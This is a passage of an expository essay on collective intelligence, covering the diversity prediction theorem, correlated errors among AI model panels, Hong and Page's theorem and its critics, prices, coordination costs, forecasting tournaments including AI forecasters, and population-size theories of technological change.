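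If the third person guesses 111 instead of 120, diversity falls from 152 to 74, but the average individual error falls further, from 168 to 75. The collective error is now 1, and the group beats its best member. Changing the estimates usually changes both terms, so the equation is a poor argument for seeking diversity for its own sake. A low average individual error guarantees a low collective error, but high diversity does not, because wild guesses increase both terms. In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) describes the roles of ability and diversity as asymmetric and accuses Page of a basic mathematical error in using the theorem to advocate diversity.

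### Correlated errors

A group's average improves on its members' estimates when their errors cancel, which happens less often when the errors are correlated. Suppose that each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and that every pair of judges has error correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term inside the brackets shrinks as the group grows, but the first does not. The average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m, and setting the two expressions equal gives the group's effective number:

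m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

At ρ = 0.5, ten judges have an effective number of 1.82, a hundred have 1.98 and a million have 1.999998. When ρ is positive, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ. The formula covers only the scatter of the errors. If every judge overestimates by 10 kg on average, the group's average will too, however many judges there are.

This limits what an operator can gain by asking many copies of one AI model the same question. The copies give different answers because the software samples words partly at random. Averaging removes that variation but not the mistakes that come from their shared training. If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average of a million answers would be about as accurate as the average from two independent judges. Giving the copies different evidence might lower the correlation. The limit doesn't apply to copies that do different parts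 of a job, because their results aren't averaged.

Combining different models helps little if they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine models provided only 2.18 effective independent votes, and a larger panel with the same correlation could provide at most about 2.6. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0 per cent. The best single model scored 71.8 per cent, and on two related datasets it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

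These results have two weaknesses. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Identifying the best model also required the answer key, so someone without one might still prefer a panel to a model chosen at random.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but their errors on 400 pairs of responses had a mean correlation of 0.56, which made the three models equivalent to 1.41 independent judges (their effective number). In a separate test, they trained two judges from the same smaller model, changing only the random seed. Adding the second judge to a panel raised its effective number by only 0.11.

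A panel can have a high effective number and still be inaccurate. On the same 400 pairs, ten judges built from five small models had an effective number of 3.75, but their majority was right 60.3 per cent of the time, counting ties as errors. The three leading models had an effective number of 1.41 and reached 93.3 per cent. The effective number measures how much a panel gains from having several members, and this gain can be too small to make up for weak members.

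### Whether diversity can beat ability

Voting and averaging combine complete answers. Lu Hong and Scott Page instead studied groups whose members improve one another's partial solutions. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they argued that a randomly selected team can outperform a team of the best individual performers.

In their theorem, each solver is a fixed rule that takes a candidate solution and returns one at least as good. No solver finds the best solution from every starting point, but for every inferior solution, at least one solver in the pool can change it. One solver has the highest average score. Team members take turns until none of them can change the result.

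Romaniega gives an example with four possible solutions and three solvers. The table lists where each solver ends up from each starting point.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Averaged over the starting points, solver 1 scores 0.75 and the others about 0.69. But a team made up of copies of solver 1 that starts at a gets stuck at b. With solver 2 on the team, solver 1 moves from a to b, solver 2 takes the one step that solver 1 can't, from b to c, and solver 1 finishes at d. Solver 3 contributes nothing, although it is just as good as solver 2 on average and also differs from solver 1.

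In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that Hong and Page's theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The proof needs every solution to have a different value, a condition Hong and Page had not stated. If two solutions tie, one solver can move from the first to the second and another can move back, so the team can switch between them forever without improving.

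With the condition added, Thompson illustrates the theorem by rolling a die to choose among six solvers. A random team chosen by fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption always find the best solution together. Ten thousand rolls will almost certainly include at least fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that solver, which by assumption sometimes fails. The random team wins because it contains every solver, including the best one. Thompson observes that this result doesn't apply to hiring, because an employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant.

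Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers looked for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle, each using three step sizes between 1 and 20. A team of ten random solvers outperformed a team of the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity, because teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median random team. She also pointed out that the simulation doesn't generally meet the theorem's assumptions, so neither supports the other.

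*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though it values her discussion of randomisation. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends diversity as the explanation and attributes the dispute partly to how people measure diversity. That reply is plausible because Thompson used the measure in Hong and Page's paper, which compares two solvers' step sizes position by position and counts the mismatches. Two solvers with the same three step sizes in a different order can therefore count as maximally diverse, even though they search in similar ways.

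Later work has narrowed the claim without settling it. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues varied how randomly the values were arranged and found that the result depended on it. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. This leaves a modest claim, that a weaker solver is worth adding if it can make progress where the stronger ones get stuck.

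Thompson's objection about cloning has less force for AI than for employees, because an operator can choose between fifty copies of the best model and a mixture of models. However, copies of a language model don't behave exactly like Hong and Page's fixed rules, because they can give different answers to the same question and divide up a task if instructed to.

### What prices can and cannot coordinate

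In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has. Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived, such as the fact that a ship is about to sail half empty. A planning office would struggle to collect such facts before they went out of date.

Hayek used tin as an example. If a mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, its price rises. Manufacturers then use less of it and switch to substitutes. They need to know only the price, not what caused the shortage, much as a chip designer can rely on a wafer's purity specification without studying crystal growth.

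In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved theorems about idealised markets. Roughly, if buyers and sellers take prices as given, markets exist for everything people care about, and preferences and technology are well behaved, then some set of prices balances supply and demand for every good. At those prices, no reallocation could make one person better off without making another worse off.

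The second conclusion fails when there are externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside a transaction. Suppose a smelter makes a profit of £20 on each tonne of metal but does £30 of damage to a fishery downstream. It pays the smelter to keep operating, although each tonne leaves the two businesses £10 worse off overall. A tax of £30 a tonne would correct this, but to set it the government would have to estimate the damage, which requires the kind of local knowledge Hayek thought central authorities lacked.

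A market may also fail to find balancing prices even when they exist. In 1960 Herbert Scarf constructed small economies in which raising the price of every scarce good and lowering the price of every surplus one makes prices cycle indefinitely. In 2009 Xi Chen and colleagues proved that computing these prices is PPAD-complete even for a fairly simple class of markets. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, and nobody knows a fast way to solve the hardest of them, which are called PPAD-complete.

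A planner with a supercomputer would face the same difficulty and would also have to collect the data. These are also worst-case results, and fast methods exist for some markets, such as those where each extra unit of a good is worth as much to a buyer as the last. Hayek's argument doesn't require an exact equilibrium, since a higher tin price leads manufacturers to use less tin even if the price never settles.

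### The cost of coordination

When people don't coordinate through prices, they have to communicate. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise channels, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. A job may not need every pair to talk, but if it did, the members of a growing group would soon have no time for anything else.

A hierarchy needs far fewer communication links than a group in which everyone talks to everyone else. If one director has ten managers, each manager has ten team leaders and each team leader has ten staff, the organisation has 1,111 people and 1,110 reporting lines, compared with 616,605 possible pairs. But a message between staff in different branches may have to pass through six links. If each link preserved 90 per cent of the content, about 53 per cent would arrive. Managers also become bottlenecks, so hierarchies work best when most problems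 can be solved within one branch.

Fewer connections can also improve a group's search for solutions. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) review evidence in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* that densely connected groups do best on easy problems, because good solutions spread quickly. On problems with many promising but inferior solutions, sparser networks do better because their members don't all adopt the same early answer. They also find that the benefits of adding members diminish and can reverse, as coordination takes more time and individuals feel less accountable.

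Even perfect communication can't speed up work that has to happen in order. If a fraction s of a job is serial and the rest divides perfectly among n workers, the speed-up is

1 / [s + (1 − s)/n]

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who set out the argument in 1967. If 5 per cent of the work is serial, ten workers are 6.9 times as fast as one and a hundred are 16.8 times as fast. No number of workers can be more than 20 times as fast, because a 100-hour job will always take at least its five serial hours.

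Time spent on coordination lowers the limit further. If each worker on the 100-hour job adds six minutes of coordination to the schedule, the fastest team has about 31 members and finishes in roughly 11 hours, while a team of 100 takes 16. Models of AI progress often represent such losses with a parallelization exponent, the power to which they raise the number of researchers to get their effective effort.

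Amdahl's law limits how much adding workers can speed up a job. Making the workers faster gets around this limit because they also finish the serial part sooner. The law also assumes a job of fixed size. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors often take on larger problems. If the additional work is all parallel, a hundred processors can do almost a hundred times as much as one in the same time.

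### Accuracy, speed and range

Condorcet's theorem, the diversity prediction theorem and the effective number concern accuracy on questions that each member could attempt alone. Amdahl's law and the channel count concern speed. Hong and Page's theorem concerns the range of problems a group can solve, because a mixed team can reach solutions that copies of its best member never would. Hayek's argument also concerns range, since it describes how an economy can respond to facts that no single participant could gather.

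Improving one of these may not improve the others. A thousand copies of an AI model could check a thousand separate documents far faster than one copy, but they would make the same kinds of mistake and get stuck on the same problems. For people, though, greater speed can also extend the range of what they can do, because some projects would take one person longer than a lifetime.

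## Human group experiments and forecasting tournaments

Psychologists have tested how far real groups meet the conditions in these theorems. Most experiments involve a few people and questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about a research field or an economy. Forecasting tournaments are larger, with thousands of people predicting real events over months or years.

### Whether some groups are smarter than others

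People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, general intelligence or g, which usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores across a set of tests. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups.

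Researchers randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Each group then played checkers against a computer.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, although the average correlation between tasks was only 0.28. One factor, which the researchers named c, explained 43 per cent of the variance, and the next largest explained 18 per cent. A group's c score correlated with its result at checkers at 0.52. The correlation was only 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the intelligence of the most intelligent member, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

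The second study, of 152 groups, gave similar results with a harder final task, an architectural design problem. More intelligent people did better on the problem when they worked alone, but the average intelligence of a group's members didn't significantly predict the group's result. The table shows what correlated with c across the two studies.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
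| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the ablest member | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Inequality in speaking turns | −0.41 |

Social sensitivity here is the score on a test of judging people's feelings from photographs of their eyes. Women scored higher on it, which largely explains the result for the proportion of women. The figure for speaking turns comes from the subset of groups that wore recording badges. That figure doesn't show that domination by a few people causes poor performance, since one person may take over because the others have little to contribute.

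The c score compares groups with one another, not with their own members, so a group with a high score could still fail the best-member test.

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak, because the factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks. In the first study by Woolley and colleagues, for example, c had a correlation of 0.86 with the visual puzzles, explaining 74 per cent of the variance, but a correlation of 0.38 with brainstorming, explaining 14 per cent. Credé and Howardson also suspected that some groups had barely tried. Such groups do badly on every task, which is enough to make scores on unrelated tasks correlate.

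Other researchers disagree about what the factor measures, or whether it exists. *High-performing teams* cites experiments by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, which would make c little more than a measure of individual intelligence. Barlow, in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, also rejects the general factor, but argues that group performance depends more on the task and on how members communicate than on their intelligence.

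The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for the general factor. The best predictor of a group's score was how its members collaborated, followed by their individual skill and the group's composition. But Woolley and another of the original researchers took part in this analysis too. Up to 2019, every replication that involved the original team or its collaborators found the factor, while every independent attempt failed at least partly.

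The evidence supports a more modest claim, that some groups do somewhat better than others across a range of tasks, partly because of how their members work together. In the studies that used c to predict performance on a later task, the correlation averaged about 0.26, half the figure from the first study. In older and larger bodies of research, the correlation between group performance and members' average intelligence is similar, at 0.28, so an employer building a team has no clear reason to prefer a test of c to ordinary ability tests.

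### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested whether copying makes a crowd less accurate. They put 144 students in Zurich into sessions of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. They learned nothing about the others' answers on two questions, saw the group's average after each round on two, and saw everyone's estimates on the other two. They were paid only for accuracy, so they had no financial incentive to conform.

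The ordinary average of the students' guesses was inaccurate even before they saw anything. Switzerland had 184 people per square kilometre, but the first guesses averaged 2,644 because a few were enormous. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and gave 132.

When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value was more often near the edge of the group's range or outside it. An official who consulted such a group might mistake its agreement for evidence that its estimate was accurate.

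Lorenz and colleagues found that collective error fell slightly under social influence, although Hemmatian and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that it rises. By the diversity prediction theorem, if diversity falls and collective error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen. The students' own answers therefore improved on average, even though the crowd's answer barely changed.

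Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* that social influence can improve a crowd's answer. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of two kinds of network, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. In a decentralized network everyone had the same number of contacts, while in a centralized one a single person was connected to everybody. Estimates became more accurate in decentralized networks and, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, less accurate in centralized ones.

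This can happen because people with better estimates tend to revise them less. Suppose a snack contains 100 calories and three people guess 104, 130 and 150, which average 128. If all three see that average, and the first person stays at 104 while the others move halfway towards it, the guesses become 104, 129 and 139, and the average falls to 124. But if the person who guessed 150 is at the centre of the network and the other two move halfway towards that guess, the average rises to 139.

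A centralized group could still improve if the person at the centre was right. In *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq and colleagues (2020) reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants and found that the effect of social influence depends on how the first estimates are distributed as well as on the network's structure. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* reports that seeing other people's votes helps if everyone has already voted independently and does harm otherwise.

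Participants in these experiments exchanged numbers or votes, whereas committee members talk to each other. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) notes that earlier studies contradicted one another about which of the two methods is better, and attributes this to the assumption that communication is either always helpful or always harmful. A discussion may also become centralized unintentionally if two or three people do most of the talking.

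### The Good Judgment Project

Forecasting is a good test of collective judgment because nobody can look up the answers in advance, and the forecasts can later be checked against events. In 2011 IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to predict world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes the first two years of the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, gave probabilities for 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

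The project scored them with the Brier score, which is

B = Σ(fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. A 50 per cent forecast scores 0.5 whether or not the event happens.

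The rule rewards honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so and a worse score of 0.60 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join an online team of up to 25. (Others traded in a prediction market.) Some people in each condition also received about 45 minutes of training, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. In the second year, the 60 best performers (about the top 2 per cent), whom the project called superforecasters, formed five teams of 12.

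The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, grouped by when people made the forecasts. It covers only questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
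| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period, working in a team lowered untrained forecasters' scores by 18 per cent (lower is better), and training lowered the scores of people working alone by 8 per cent. These are individual scores, so teamwork improved people's own judgment before anyone combined their forecasts. In the first year, even people who saw only the distribution of others' forecasts did better than those who saw no one else's forecasts. This fits Becker's result better than the usual reading of Lorenz's.

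The superforecasters' score was 32 per cent lower than that of the trained teams. If their first-year success had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports that they did not, two years in a row. Selection clearly identified real skill. It is less clear how much teamwork added, because all 60 superforecasters joined elite teams and none worked alone for comparison.

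*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) draws on more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. It found that accurate forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open-minded habits of thought.

The project also gained accuracy from the way it combined forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts, and then pushed the combined probability p towards 0 or 1, using a formula such as

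p′ = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

With a = 2, a combined forecast of 70 per cent becomes about 84 per cent. The adjustment makes sense if several people each reached 70 per cent from different evidence, because someone who had all that evidence would be more confident than any of them. If they all read the same newspaper article, their errors are correlated and the adjustment makes the group overconfident.

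### AI forecasters

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) found that the combined forecasts of 12 language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people. It used only 31 questions, too few to detect a moderate difference, and the models are now long out of date. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested newer models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best appeared to outperform the human crowd but were still significantly worse than superforecasters.

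Researchers often test models on events that have already happened, and the answer can leak in, for instance when a search tool returns an article published after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this leakage as a reason to doubt several claims that models match superforecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids the problem by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half of a system's overall score comes from "market" questions, taken from prediction platforms, and half from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics.

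ForecastBench counts only one of the two terms in the Brier score, so its scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

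The institute tested the assumption that each system is exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption were true, was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. By convention, researchers reject the assumption only when the p-value is below 0.05. The systems are therefore statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but this doesn't establish that they are equally accurate, because the data are also compatible with a modest gap in either direction.

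A more serious weakness is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Newer systems have answered different questions, so the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this use of a 2024 baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

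In 2026 an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, competing against people who answered the same questions at the same time. This avoids comparing the AI with human forecasts frozen at an earlier date, although winning a single tournament takes some luck as well as skill.

ForecastBench now mostly compares groups of models with groups of people, without requiring the two sides to use equal resources. A commenter on the institute's October post complained that it compared a single model's forecast with the median of many superforecasters, which gives the human side the benefit of averaging. Cassi's system, by contrast, combines several models. One part generates sub-questions and searches for recent information, the models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning to produce the final probability.

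Market prices are a third kind of collective forecast, and they are hard to beat. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the market price they could see when they answered. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 entrants had done worse than the price. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons, which was needed because a few of so many entrants would look good by chance. Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. A program that only copied the price would therefore rank very highly.

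### Combining people and machines

As with any panel of judges, people and AI models should combine well if they are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Schoenegger and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 and Claude 2. Showing a model the human crowd's median improved its accuracy by 17 to 28 per cent. But simply averaging the human forecast with the model's original one was more accurate still, probably because the model had made that forecast independently.

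Whether this holds for current systems is unsettled. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, an approach the firm has a commercial interest in promoting. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint, gives some support to the case for including superforecasters. It measures how much combining a forecast with the market price improves on the price alone. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, the models added almost nothing, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but only one round of their forecasts was available. If that difference is real, a person with access to a market would gain more from consulting superforecasters than from consulting a model.

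### How experts have done on AI progress

Forecasters have a poorer record on AI itself. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several AI benchmarks by June 2022. They predicted about 13 per cent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best score was about 50 per cent. They also underestimated progress on a test of academic knowledge, but slightly overestimated progress in making image classifiers resistant to tampering.

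In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. The experts were closer, which suggests that skill at forecasting geopolitics doesn't transfer fully to technology.

The institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Forecasting itself is another example of underestimated progress. In its October 2025 post, the institute quoted the statistician Nate Silver as expecting AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years,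 while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Nine months later, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity.

These errors are not independent. Someone who underestimates how fast models improve in general will be too low on every benchmark, so ten misses may reflect a single mistake. The record is a reason to raise such a panel's forecasts of benchmark scores, but it is weaker evidence about the panel's forecasts of economic effects, which depend on how quickly people adopt the systems.

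### Short questions and long-range judgment

The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for more than 418. Superforecasters' scores improved from 0.25 in a question's first week to 0.07 in its last, when much of the uncertainty had gone. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes a similar point about AI systems, because the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

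A forecaster can do well on tournament questions by starting from how often similar events have happened and watching the news. Neither method helps much with predicting the state of AI in thirty years, because few past cases resemble it and no news will settle the question soon. Tournaments also need questions with a clear answer by a fixed date, such as whether a model will score above 80 per cent on a test by December. This excludes broader questions, such as whether AI will leave people better off.

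Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to score. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 1 per cent a year. On average, a forecaster who says 3 per cent every year will have a Brier score only 0.0008 worse than one who says 1 per cent. A century without the catastrophe wouldn't settle which of them was right either, because the chance of such a century is 37 per cent if the annual risk is 1 per cent and about 5 per cent if it is 3 per cent.

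## The historical record of human collective intelligence

Group experiments last hours, and even forecasting tournaments last only a few years. History and archaeology cover whole populations over thousands of years, but nobody assigned people at random to large or small societies. Larger populations have generally had more technology, which could mean that more people invent more things. It could also mean that better technology feeds more people, as when good fishing nets allow an island to support a larger population.

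### The collective brain

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that societies act as collective brains. Inventions emerge as people copy one another, much as thoughts emerge from firing neurons, and don't depend on rare geniuses. New ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan sold theirs. Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection after reading the same two authors and travelling among islands.

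Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that the rate of innovation depends partly on how many people each person can learn from, which rises as a population grows or becomes more connected. It also depends on how accurately people copy each other and how much their copies vary, because a few mistakes turn out to be improvements. Too many connections could reduce that variety, but Muthukrishna and Henrich think real societies are still far from that point.

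They acknowledge that they rely on selected cases because nobody has analysed a random set of innovations. Simultaneous discoveries show that someone else could have discovered natural selection without Darwin, but they are weaker evidence that talent is unimportant, since Wallace was an exceptional naturalist too.

### Why a small population might lose skills

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gives the argument a mathematical form. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next model. The average skill then changes in each generation by

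Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β how widely the copies vary. A larger N helps because the best of many attempts is likely to be better than the best of a few. Skill grows only if N exceeds a threshold,

N\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The threshold rises steeply with the difficulty of the skill. It is about 620 learners when α/β is 7, 1,670 when α/β is 8 and 4,550 when α/β is 9. A population whose pool of learners fell from 4,000 to 800 would keep improving at the easiest of these skills but start to get worse at the middle one.

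Henrich applies this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of those and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Henrich estimates that about 800 Tasmanians were learning any given craft.

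Some archaeologists suggest that the Tasmanians gave up tools that no longer suited their climate. Henrich counters that the people of Tierra del Fuego, which is at least as cold and had similar prey, used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both Henrich's model and the evidence for it. They point out that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Yet the Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. Under Henrich's model, the harder skills should have declined first.

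Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents rather than from the best craftsman. If they learned only from their parents, or always copied the most common technique, population size would not affect skill. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper covered learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, Δz is multiplied by p, so change is slower, but the threshold stays the same unless p is zero.

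The reply answers the objection about parents well, because people do sometimes copy experts. But it leaves the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and says that little in the theory depends on it. If so, Tasmania illustrates how a population might lose skills but is poor evidence that this has happened.

### Fishing tools in Oceania

Islands offer a better test because the sea limits how many people can learn from one another. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. According to Ridley's newspaper column on the study, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a crab trap with a baited lever has 16.

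In a sample of ten Pacific island societies, those with larger populations tended to have more kinds of tools and more complex tools. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But the Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000 people, had only 19 kinds, fewer than Tikopia had with 1,500 people. With only ten cases, one unusual island can noticeably change the result. The correlation also doesn't show whether larger populations led to better tools or better tools allowed populations to grow.

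By 2016 Vaesen and colleagues had found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two, including Kline and Boyd's, supported the population hypothesis. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, covered 40 groups and found that population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how many tools they had. Even these results could reflect specialisation, because a larger society can support full-time blacksmiths, who have more time to practise. Neither study controlled for this.

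Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies used census figures for groups in frequent contact with their neighbours. The model concerns everyone who shares knowledge, so a village of 200 that trades with twenty others may share knowledge with thousands of people. The objection is a reasonable one, and it makes the negative studies poor tests of the model, but it doesn't make them evidence for it.

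Laboratory results are also mixed. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups accumulated more skill. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports that people making paper planes improved over successive generations when they could see one earlier plane, but not two or four. Larger groups produced better planes to copy, but comparing several may have overloaded people's memories.

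### Regions separated after the ice age

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer tested the idea for the world as a whole. He assumed that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on population size, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population. He also assumed that, for most of history, population grew to the largest size that technology could feed. Together, these assumptions imply that larger populations grow at a faster percentage rate.

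World population grew roughly like this until the 1960s. In the estimates Kremer used, it took about 1,200 years to double from 170 million in AD 1, but about 65 years to double from 1.6 billion in 1900. The ancient figures are weak evidence, because researchers partly infer early populations from how people obtained their food, which builds some of the relationship into the data. Some models of AI progress rely on a similar feedback loop.

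Kremer's comparison of regions deals better with reverse causation. Rising seas divided the world into regions whose populations had little or no contact for about 10,000 years. He assumed that these regions began with similar technology, so the largest had the most people only because they had the most land. If more people produce more inventions, the largest regions should have ended up with the best technology, and therefore with the most people per square kilometre.

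| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 4.9 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

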